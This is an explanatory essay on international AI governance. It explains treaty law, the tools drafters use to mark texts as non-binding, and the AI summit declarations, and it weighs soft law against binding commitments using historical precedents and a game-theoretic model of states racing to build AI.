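# Why international AI agreements tend to be non-binding, and whether broad agendas make consensus harder

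## What makes an agreement binding, and what governments have signed on AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence are joint texts in which governments set out how they mean to develop, use or control the technology. Most date from 2023 or later. The United Kingdom hosted the first of a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023. Nearly all the agreements are non-binding, which means the governments that endorse them make a political promise but take on no legal duty. The main exception is a treaty on AI and human rights that the Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation, opened for signature in 2024. Since the first summit, the agenda has widened from the safety of the most capable models to include jobs, energy, development and access to computing power. People who follow the negotiations disagree about whether this has made agreement harder or easier.

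In February 2026 the US government took two positions on AI that seem to contradict each other. On Friday 20 February, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that his government "totally" rejects global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Some reporters, including one at the US news site Common Dreams, concluded from the speech that the United States would apparently not endorse the summit's declaration. But both the United States and China had endorsed it when it was released late on Saturday, a day later than most people expected (Fortune, 2026).

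Whether this was a contradiction depends on what "global governance" covers. If it includes voluntary cooperation on AI, Washington rejected on Friday what it joined on Saturday. There is no contradiction if the term means only rules and bodies with authority over states. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) adopts this second reading and took the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The drafting history also fits that reading. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials in Brussels circulated on 10 February, already had the phrase "voluntary and non-binding" in the places where it appears in the final text, so the phrase was not added in response to the speech.

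### When a text is a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and interpreting treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". International organisations can also be parties to treaties, so the European Union could sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

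Because of the words about designation, a document's title is weak evidence of whether it is a treaty, as two cases at the International Court of Justice show. In 2017 the court held that a "memorandum of understanding" between Kenya and Somalia was a treaty. In May 2025, in a dispute between Gabon and Equatorial Guinea, it held that a document with "Convention" in its title was not a treaty.

Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the states meant to be legally bound. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that clarifies international law, is now setting out this rule in draft conclusions on non-binding texts. Rolf Einar Fife presented the first five in June 2026 in his *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee* (2026). The fourth bases the test on the participants' intention, which they may state outright. If they have not, it must be inferred case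 by case from the text and circumstances as a whole.

There is some disagreement about whether to presume that an agreement is binding when the signs are unclear. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) wrote in *The Concept of Legalization* that lawyers assume significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Some members of the International Law Commission (ILC) resisted presumptions. Santalova (2026), an assistant to the Commission's Russian member, records in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* the argument that a text is not binding just because it lacks a clause disclaiming legal force. The question matters in practice for AI because political offices produce the summit declarations in a hurry, and the people who draft such texts are often not lawyers.

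A state usually becomes bound by a treaty in stages. Negotiators settle the text, and a representative signs it. If the treaty requires ratification, as most large ones do, signing does not yet bind the state to carry out the terms. But until the state makes clear that it will not join, Article 18 of the Vienna rules forbids it to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved. The treaty's obligations begin only when it enters into force, often after a set number of ratifications. The parties must then perform it in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27).

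States can agree to skip ratification. The memorandum between Kenya and Somalia, for example, became binding on signature. But the United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has still not ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law. It also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and that signature alone does not oblige it to carry the convention out.

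A non-binding text needs no approval from Congress, as the United States explained in a submission to the International Law Commission. A treaty in the sense of the US Constitution needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, although presidents also conclude many binding agreements on their own authority or under a statute. Since 2022, Congress has asked for more information about non-binding texts. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes an amendment that, for the first time, extended the law on reporting international agreements to Congress to cover non-binding texts. The State Department must report those that could reasonably be expected to have a significant effect on US foreign policy, plus any that certain members of the foreign affairs committees ask about. It has to report a text only after the government has concluded it, so the law gives Congress no veto.

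When a state breaks a treaty, an injured state can bring a legal claim, demand reparation and, within limits, suspend benefits it owes in return. Under a non-binding text, Abbott and colleagues note, governments can still complain, argue from shared norms and apply political pressure, but they have no legal remedies. In 2000 they thought it an open empirical question whether this difference changes what states do, at least where no court or agency backs the treaty. They added that states seem to believe it does, given how carefully they word their agreements.

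### How drafters signal that a text does not bind

That care has produced a fairly stable vocabulary. The US government reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for texts it means to be binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* recommends "should", "intend to" or "expect to" instead of "shall"; "participants" instead of "parties"; and "come into operation" instead of "enter into force". It advises against closing formulas such as "Done at" and against stating that versions in different languages are equally authentic, since both are customary in treaties. It also recommends avoiding "will", which some countries treat as non-binding but the United States does not always.

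The New Delhi declaration, in the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), follows most of this advice. It refers to "participants" and "endorsing countries" rather than parties, and has no clause on ratification or entry into force. Its main verbs are "recognize", "acknowledge" and, above all, "take note of", which in diplomatic usage means registering that something exists without approving it. The endorsers take note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of AI use cases, a network of scientific institutions and several handbooks, nearly all labelled "voluntary", "non-binding" or both. The exception is one use of "will", in a promise to work on "shared understanding", which appears alongside the words "while respecting national sovereignty".

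Those labels apply to the separate initiatives and, in the closing paragraph, to "guidelines and principles". No sentence states that the declaration as a whole has no legal force. Such a disclaimer would have been simpler, because under the Commission's fifth draft conclusion it is "normally sufficient" to settle what the participants intended. The word "normally" allows for texts that contradict themselves, for instance by disclaiming legal force and then providing for dispute settlement. The missing disclaimer makes little practical difference in New Delhi, because the declaration contains almost nothing that a state could fail to perform.

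A text can also combine binding and non-binding provisions. Santalova recounts that during the Commission's debates, one member pointed to two regional codes of conduct on crime at sea. The states involved declared each code non-binding except for a single provision, on mutual assistance in one and on consultations in the other. A government that wanted one binding duty in an otherwise non-binding AI declaration would therefore have a precedent, although the legal classification of such mixed texts is unsettled. The Commission's special rapporteur had written that a binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty, and he promised to address the exceptions in his commentary.

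The United States objects to the phrase "non-binding agreement". It argues that most governments use "agreement" only for binding texts, and that using the word for both kinds would remove a useful way to tell them apart. It prefers "instrument" or "arrangement". The Commission has kept "agreement" for now, with a provision that this does not affect how states use the word in their own practice.

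### Obligation, precision and delegation

International commitments differ in more than whether they are binding. Abbott and colleagues, scholars of politics and law, proposed measuring how "legalised" an arrangement is on three scales. Obligation is the degree to which states are legally bound. Precision is how clearly the rules define what states must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority states give third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make new rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

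One clause of the New Delhi declaration concerns the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is meant to give more countries access to the basic resources for building AI. The endorsers only "take note of" this charter, and they call it "voluntary and non-binding". This clause has the lowest grade of obligation on the scholars' scale because it explicitly denies legal intent. Its precision is also low, because it doesn't specify which resources, how much access, for whom or by when, and two honest observers could not agree on whether a country had honoured it. Delegation is absent, because no court, agency or secretariat has a role. These ratings put the clause in the last of the eight rows in the scholars' grid, where they list the Group of 7 and the balance of power.

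A different clause on the same subject might say that each party *shall* reserve *one per cent* of its public AI computing capacity for researchers from low-income countries, and that *an independent panel* shall rule on complaints. That clause would be high on all three scales, like the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. Without the panel, it would resemble the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which bound states to detailed limits on ozone-depleting chemicals and delegated little. If "one per cent" also became "an appropriate share", the clause would still be law, but it would resemble the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer of 1985, whose main commitments were so general that they amounted to exhortation. If the one per cent stayed but "shall" became "intends to", the clause would most resemble the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which Cold War rivals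 set out principles on security, borders and human rights. Its signatories made clear that it was not a treaty by specifying that it could not be registered with the United Nations, but it was at least moderately precise, and more so than the Vienna Convention.

So whether an agreement is binding does not determine how precise it is. Many treaties are vague. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty the parties promise "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, and governments have argued ever since over what that requires. Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues attribute such vagueness much more to deliberate choice than to poor drafting. Many political commitments, by contrast, are exact. Agenda 21, the environmental programme that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, is long and detailed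 but not binding.

Precise wording matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. National courts can turn a loose standard such as "due care" into usable rules over many cases. Few international courts have that kind of authority, so the governments that a loosely worded agreement is supposed to restrain mostly decide what it means. An AI treaty could be fully binding and still leave its parties a good deal of freedom if it required "appropriate" safety measures but gave no body the authority to decide what is appropriate.

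### Scope, depth and participation

None of the three scales measures how much a commitment requires parties to change their behavior. Abbott and colleagues illustrate this with speed limits. A limit of 55 miles per hour is binding and exact, but it doesn't slow drivers who would have gone 50 anyway. An instruction to "drive slowly" is vaguer but might slow them down.

This is an agreement's *depth*, meaning how far it requires its parties to do what they would not otherwise do. The 55-mile limit is shallow for those drivers. An AI treaty would also be shallow if it required its parties to run safety tests that their companies already ran. It would be deep if it required them to stop the release of a model that failed.

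*Scope* is the number and variety of issues in one text. The New Delhi declaration has a broad scope, with seven pillars that range from energy efficiency to the use of AI in science. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covers only nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

*Participation* is how many states join and whether the most important ones are among them. An agreement can have many members and still lack an important one. For example, about 60 countries and organisations endorsed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, did not.

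Claims about AI diplomacy often confuse how many subjects an agreement covers, how much it demands of governments, and how many governments take part. A complaint that a summit tried to do "too much" may refer to any of the three, and each has a different remedy. The word "broad" is especially ambiguous because it can describe the agenda or the coalition, and a broad agenda does not necessarily go with a broad coalition. For example, the 2024 Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's theme of safety, and its leaders' declaration had 11 endorsers, compared with 29 for Bletchley's.

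### The main texts

The table runs from the first intergovernmental principles on AI to the New Delhi summit. Counts of endorsers can change after a summit closes, as New Delhi's did. The first reports, such as TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026), gave 86 countries and two international organisations. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) gave 91 endorsers. The Indian government's list has 92: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The figure for the Council of Europe convention is from the day it opened for signature.

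| Text | Date | Legal status | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | May 2019 | Non-binding recommendation | 42 countries at adoption | Yes | No |
| G7 Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 | Non-binding | 7 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Non-binding | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
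| UN General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Non-binding | Consensus, no vote | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration | May 2024 | Non-binding | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | Non-binding | Consensus, no vote | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | September 2024 | Treaty, binding on those that ratify once in force | 9 countries and the EU | Signed | No |
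| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Non-binding | About 60 | No | Yes |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Non-binding | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency | Yes | Yes |

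## The case for non-binding declarations

Only one of those nine texts, the Council of Europe's convention, is a treaty. Scholars of international cooperation have argued for decades that governments often have good reasons to choose a non-binding text, even when they could have had a treaty, so the other eight may not simply reflect a failure to agree on anything firmer.

Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) argues that a treaty makes a promise more believable because the state publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it. This helps when partners fear being cheated. But a treaty also takes time, usually needs approval at home and leaves less room to change course, so states have little reason to use one when they can do without the extra credibility. Lipson gives exchange rates as an example. After the Bretton Woods system of fixed rates collapsed in 1971, governments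 signed new treaties to restore it, but the currency markets overwhelmed them. From the mid-1970s, governments relied instead on a series of informal accords, such as the Plaza communiqué of 1985.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal made a more general version of the argument in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). According to the summary in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), states tend to want binding law when cooperation would bring large gains and cheating would be tempting and harmful. They tend to choose softer forms when a deal is hard to reach because there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification is difficult, the subject is politically charged or the gains would be uneven. AI arguably meets all five conditions. Abbott and Snidal accepted that soft law is sometimes a step towards a treaty, but thought that "often it is preferable on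 its own terms".

### Speed and ratification

Treaties can take years to negotiate. Lipson gives figures for the main nuclear arms agreements of the Cold War: eight years for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, more than three for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and more than two for SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic weapons. By contrast, the New Delhi declaration went from a revised draft to endorsement in eleven days. The comparison is too favorable to the declaration, though, because some of its speed comes from how little countries had to agree to. Arms negotiators spend much of their time on numbers and inspections, and the declaration has neither.

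A treaty that negotiators have finished can still fail at ratification. One of the two Panama Canal treaties of 1977 passed the US Senate by a single vote, after intense lobbying by President Carter and significant amendments. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, explained the difficulty: "The Canal has a constituency and the treaty has no constituency." Governments that foresee this trouble may not try for a treaty. In 1991, the United States and the European Community dropped the idea of a treaty on competition policy, partly because Congress and the European member states would have had to approve it. Instead, they discussed regular meetings, exchanges of information and a way to settle disputes.

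SALT II shows that an agreement can have some effect without ratification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in 1979 after seven years of talks, but the Senate never approved it. In 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviets showed the same restraint. President Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, confirmed this policy the next year. The United States did not exceed the treaty's overall limits until December 1986, a year after it would have expired. Each side accused the other of violations, but for several years the unratified treaty worked roughly as a political commitment.

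Avoiding ratification helps the officials who negotiate, but not necessarily the public. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) found that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and other binding agreements in US practice, and that they have traditionally escaped the domestic rules that apply to binding ones. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments may choose informal bodies because domestic opposition rules out formal ones, or because negotiators want to keep their own autonomy. States may also disagree about the form, and power then helps determine whose preference prevails. So the adoption of a non-binding text doesn't show that it was the best instrument for the problem, or even that most governments preferred it.

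### Revision and the cost of being wrong

Defenders of soft law argue that it is especially useful for subjects that change quickly. Under the Vienna Convention's default rule, an amendment to a treaty doesn't bind a party that has not accepted it, so a revised treaty can leave its members under two different sets of rules. Non-binding texts avoid this problem. One example is the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD runs a framework through which companies report how they apply the code, and the framework can be revised without amending a treaty. The OECD introduced it around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. By the New Delhi summit a year later, according to Brookings, work was already under way on a second version, which was due to take up some recommendations from outside researchers.

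A related argument concerns promises that turn out to be mistaken. Guzman, a legal scholar, asks why states often make their promises less credible by choosing soft law or leaving out monitoring and dispute settlement, when international law already has few ways to enforce promises. Guzman's explanation is that when a state breaks a binding promise, the penalty is usually a loss for the parties as a group.

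Suppose two governments promise to run a certain safety test on AI models, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the technology will change so much that one of them abandons the test. If the promise is a treaty, the government that breaks it loses 100 units of reputation. Under an ordinary business contract, the party in breach would pay damages to the other, so the pair would lose nothing overall. But the reputation one government loses does not pass to the other, so the treaty carries an expected joint loss of 10 units. It is worth having only if the extra compliance it produces is worth more than that. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) lists avoiding such losses among the reasons states choose soft law.

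The case for non-binding declarations is stronger when governments are less certain about what they should promise. It is weaker when they know what they want from each other but fear that one of them will cheat, because then the promise needs a penalty to be useful. AI has problems of both kinds. Governments do not yet know which safety tests are worth requiring, which favours an agreement they can easily abandon. But a promise to hold back a profitable or militarily useful model would be tempting to break even if everybody understood it well.

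### Rivals and ambitious promises

A non-binding text is also easier for rivals to join. In Lipson's most dramatic case, the United States and the Soviet Union settled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 without a treaty. As part of the bargain, Washington told Moscow that it expected to remove American missiles from Turkey, and kept this secret to limit the damage to its reputation. Koremenos (2011) quotes a more general explanation from the legal scholar Jacob Cogan, that informal agreements can take account of differences in power and interests that states can't acknowledge formally. Weaker states use informality too. The BRIC countries (Brazil, Russia, India and China), for example, used their informal forum to negotiate with more powerful states (Vabulas 2011).

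The record on AI fits this argument, but it is weak evidence. The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, and there is no AI treaty that both have signed. But the only treaty to compare comes from a European organisation, and China took no part in negotiating it. Nobody has asked the two countries to sign the same AI treaty, so it is a matter of judgement how much their joint participation depended on the declarations being non-binding.

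Including every country also makes it harder to agree on anything ambitious. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which began in September 2025 and met in Geneva in July 2026, is open to all member states. Its co-chairs defended this by saying that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) agrees that universality gives the forum its legitimacy, but says it also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The first round ended with an 18-page summary by the co-chairs. The hope is that the second, in New York in May 2027, will produce common understandings on priorities.

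Companies can also sign up to non-binding texts directly, which they can't do with a treaty. This matters more for AI than for most subjects of diplomacy, because private companies build nearly all of the leading models. The G7, for example, wrote its code of conduct for these companies.

Defenders of soft law argue that it can be more ambitious than a treaty. Every government's lawyers will try to weaken a sentence that a court might one day apply. Shaffer and Pollack report that defenders of soft law therefore expect states to accept deeper cooperation when no court can apply the text. A treaty can gain the same freedom by including non-binding terms. The Paris Agreement on climate change sets a specific limit for global warming, which governments have reaffirmed repeatedly, but the limit doesn't legally bind any of them.

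A non-binding declaration leaves negotiators free to agree to stronger wording only as long as they believe nobody will use the text as law. Shaffer and Pollack argue that when a soft text becomes linked to a binding regime, for example because judges use it to interpret a treaty, states bargain over it as hard as they would over the treaty. The AI summits have had this freedom but made little use of it. The New Delhi declaration's clause on access to AI resources is vague even though it is non-binding, so something other than fear of courts must be keeping the wording weak.

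### Guidelines that became treaties, and principles that did not

Many people who would prefer a treaty still support declarations as a step towards one. Abbott and Snidal describe three routes to deeper cooperation. States can start with a general treaty and add detail, start with a few members and admit more, or start with a non-binding text and later make it binding. The rules on trade in dangerous chemicals followed the third route.

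In the early 1980s, a company could export a pesticide that its own government had banned without the importing country knowing about the ban. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides, which Hough says was inspired by the disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the year before. The UN Environment Programme followed in 1987 with guidelines on the trade in chemicals. In 1989 the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, under which governments receive information about a hazardous chemical and decide whether to accept future imports of it. According to the FAO, a joint programme put the procedure into practice from 1992.

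The Rotterdam Convention's official history describes the later steps. At the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, governments used Agenda 21, a non-binding text, to call for a binding version of the procedure by 2000. Negotiations began in March 1996 and finished in March 1998, two years early. Governments adopted the convention that September, and it entered into force in February 2004. Between those dates they ran the new procedure voluntarily, and more than 170 countries named national authorities to operate it. The treaty's preamble, as printed in the British government's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure* (FCDO, 2004), acknowledges the work done under the voluntary scheme.

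Rules on nuclear accidents developed faster and in a less orderly way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) issued guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents across borders in 1985, according to an IAEA history. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. On 21 May the IAEA's board called for a meeting of experts to draft binding agreements, and on 26 September governments adopted one convention on notification and another on assistance. The notification convention entered into force a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

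This case supports the stepping-stone argument less than it first appears to. The guidelines probably saved the drafters time, and the IAEA reprinted both sets alongside the working drafts in its record of the negotiations. But the political will came from the accident. The reporting guidelines were already in place when the reactor exploded, yet the Soviet Union did not report it promptly. Getting from the board's decision to a finished treaty took only four months, so treaties need not be slow when governments badly want one.

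Before the 1992 Rio summit, the United States and other industrialised countries wanted a treaty on forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that it would limit their control over their own land, when richer countries had cleared much of their own forest long ago and were offering little money in return. Governments settled for the Forest Principles, a statement with the words "non-legally binding" in its title. They kept talking through a series of UN panels and forums, and in 2007 they adopted another non-binding text on forests.

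These cases differ most clearly in what the non-binding texts contained. The chemicals guidelines described a procedure that officials could operate, so by the time treaty talks began, governments had several years' experience of what it cost and whether it worked. The nuclear guidelines specified what governments should report and to whom, but the Forest Principles contained no comparable procedure.

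Interests also conflicted much more sharply over forests. Sharing information about a pesticide is fairly cheap, and a government has little to lose from promising to report a nuclear accident if its neighbours promise the same. A forest treaty would have affected who could use large amounts of land, and who would pay to leave it alone. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft law tends to grow into hard law where there is little conflict over who gains and who loses. Where that conflict is serious, states are more likely to use soft law to obstruct hard law, or the reverse. Three cases can't prove this, and a disaster helped in each of the two successes, but they suggest that a text's initial non-binding status is a poor guide to whether it will become law.

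AI fits both patterns in part. Methods for testing models are a bit like the chemicals procedure, because officials can try them out and improve them before they become compulsory. Access to computing power and limits on what the leading companies may build look more like the forest case.

### What the AI summits produced without a treaty

Defenders of the summits can point to two lasting products. One is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on general-purpose AI that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the international panel of experts that writes it. The United Kingdom published the second full edition shortly before the New Delhi summit, where Bengio presented it. According to Brookings, it covers the capabilities and risks of current systems, including AI agents, and discusses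 practical measures such as "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises specific safeguards if a model reaches a given level of capability. It also openly describes the gaps in the evidence and the immaturity of many tests.

The other product is a network of national institutes that test advanced models. Governments set up both the institutes and the network without a treaty. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. At Seoul in 2024, governments agreed to link such institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco that November.

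Both have changed since, mostly by moving away from the word "safety". In February 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A few months later, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a similar focus on national security and a new emphasis on helping American industry. By early 2026, it was working on standards for the security and interoperability of AI agents. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

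These changes can support either side of the argument. The network survived a change of US government, and Brookings described the American centre in March 2026 as still involved in convening it. An organisation with a fixed mandate to promote "AI safety" might have lost its most important member. But the flexibility that helps a non-binding text keep up with technology also exposes it to changes in domestic politics. Two governments altered the purpose of their institutes without consulting anybody abroad, and they could close them just as easily.

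The report and the network both produce knowledge, which is useful to a government whether or not other governments do their share. Neither requires a country to give up anything it wants. They are therefore good evidence that states can pool research without a treaty, but not evidence about whether states would restrain themselves without one.

### Cheap signatures and lost treaties

Critics reply that governments sign these texts because signing has no consequences for them. The legal scholar Jan Klabbers, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, joked that breaking soft law must be a "soft violation", to be punished with "soft sanctions". On this view, the long lists of endorsers at AI summits show only that the texts are empty.

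Signing a non-binding declaration must matter somewhat to governments, because they sometimes refuse. The United States didn't sign the Paris statement in 2025, although it was no more binding than the one the country endorsed a year later. The care governments take over the wording also suggests that signing matters to them. But a government may refuse only because it dislikes the message or wants voters at home to see it refuse, so a refusal doesn't show that signing would have changed what the government did. Only what states and companies do afterwards can show whether voluntary promises change behaviour. Defenders have a better reply, which is that declarations require little partly so that governments will join the discussions, and some of those governments then fund things like testing institutes that no declaration could have forced on them.

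A second objection is that soft texts can do harm by using up the political will that might have produced a treaty. A government that has endorsed a declaration can tell its public that it has acted. Shaffer and Pollack go further and argue that states unhappy with existing law sometimes promote soft texts to undermine it. Forests may be an example of the first problem, since fifteen years of meetings after Rio gave governments a way to appear busy while the prospects of a treaty got no better.

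Still, the Forest Principles didn't displace a treaty in 1992, because the attempt to get one had already failed. The objection holds only where governments would otherwise have agreed on something binding, which is hard to show for AI. The Council of Europe negotiated its convention during the same period as the first two summits and opened it for signature four months after Seoul, so the declarations did not prevent that treaty. They may have reduced the pressure on governments to attempt a treaty on frontier AI that included both the United States and China, but no such negotiation was under way.

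## The case for binding commitments

Some campaigners and scholars want a treaty on frontier AI, which governments have not tried to negotiate. Their best-known appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asks governments to agree on "red lines" by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". A red line is a flat ban on an AI behavior or a use of AI. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

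The organisers give examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on systems that can copy themselves without human permission. But they endorse no particular list and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That probably made the call easier to sign, but it postpones the hardest part of the negotiation. By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement, although heads of state had issued a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the UN Secretary-General had called in November for a framework within a year.

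A commitment can also be binding without being international. The president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, calls on every country to pass and enforce its own laws (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026). These would require companies to get a licence before developing or releasing a system, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and stop work on the most dangerous capabilities. Countries would also close their markets to companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. Exclusion from a large market could influence foreign companies without a treaty, but it would do little to stop a rival government from running its own programme.

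### What critics said about New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration drew this kind of criticism on the day it came out. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the industry, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), which drew on interviews by the news agency AFP. Kak argued that the US endorsement, after the refusal in Paris, showed that the agenda had the industry's approval and did not meaningfully protect the public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has signed the Global Call, thought the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to build on them with binding ones.

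Kak's inference from the US signature is suggestive but not conclusive, since the US may have had several reasons to change its position. The complaint about generic wording is easier to check. On the dangers of AI, the declaration states that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". No government could break that promise, yet each can cite its signature as evidence that it takes the subject seriously. Putting the same sentence in a treaty would not make it any more substantial. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already described AI governance initiatives as more a patchwork of guiding principles than a set of binding rules.

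### The race as a game

The more general argument for enforcement comes from game theory. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that each choose between pausing development of more capable AI and racing ahead. In each cell of the table, the first number is what country A gets and the second is what country B gets.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
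| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Gan builds these payoffs from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and strategic control of the technology at 4. The two share control equally unless one races alone and takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while a country that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. The numbers are only illustrative, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

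Now suppose the two governments sign a declaration that promises restraint but provides for no inspections or penalties. If B keeps its word, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by showing restraint. If B breaks its word, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by showing restraint. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B can reason in the same way. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had shown restraint. The promise fails even if both governments sincerely prefer mutual restraint, because signing it changed none of the payoffs.

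A penalty can make restraint the better choice. A country gains 0.7 by racing while its rival holds back, so a penalty that is certain has to exceed 0.7. If cheating is detected only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 1.4. If it is detected one time in ten, the penalty has to exceed 7, which is more than survival and sole control are worth together.

No court could collect such a fine from the United States or China. In Gan's model, the penalty is that the other country starts racing again. If that country discovers the cheating in time, the cheater's payoff drops from 3.2 to 1.0, a loss of 2.2. A 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to cancel the expected gain of 0.7, which is about 32 per cent of 2.2. The threat is believable because a country that discovers cheating does better by racing (1.0) than by waiting (0.6).

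Deterrence is harder than this suggests. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared disaster from a single successful violation would want much better odds, and might not be willing to pay for them. In Gan's example, neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement, which limits them to about a 49 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time at the start of the pause. Monitoring also can't create the trust needed to begin, because if each country expects the other to race from the first day, racing is still its best response.

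Gan's main result is that such an agreement weakens over time. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats later catches up faster. The trailing country needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it starts cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it starts after two years. From about month 19, deterring cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about month 32, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

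All this assumes that both governments rank the outcomes as in the table, and they may not. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players get 2 each per round if both cut corners, but only 1 each if both play safe. Safety becomes the better joint policy only if the cumulative risk of disaster over the whole race can exceed about 13 per cent. A government that thinks the risk is much lower, or that expects large economic gains from rapid progress, doesn't face a dilemma. It would rather both countries raced, so even a well-designed treaty won't interest it.

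### What legal form adds

Gan's table does not depend on whether a promise is legally binding. The two countries need a good chance of detecting cheating and a believable way to respond to it, and a political commitment could in principle provide for both. The unratified SALT II treaty held for several years partly because each superpower could monitor the other's missiles and could have built more of its own.

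Breaking a treaty damages a country's reputation more than breaking a non-binding agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects reputational damage to be the main reason to comply if countries have no technical means of halting each other's AI development. But nobody knows whether it would outweigh the gain from racing alone.

The practical argument for a treaty seems stronger than the reputational one. Inspectors would need access to private data centres, and a company can refuse foreign officials unless domestic law makes it admit them. A treaty can oblige governments to pass such laws and pay for an inspectorate. The precedents that treaty drafters cite for intrusive inspections, such as the START I treaty on nuclear weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention, are all binding. States may have had other reasons for choosing treaties, but there is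 no comparable record of governments opening sensitive sites to rivals under a non-binding declaration.

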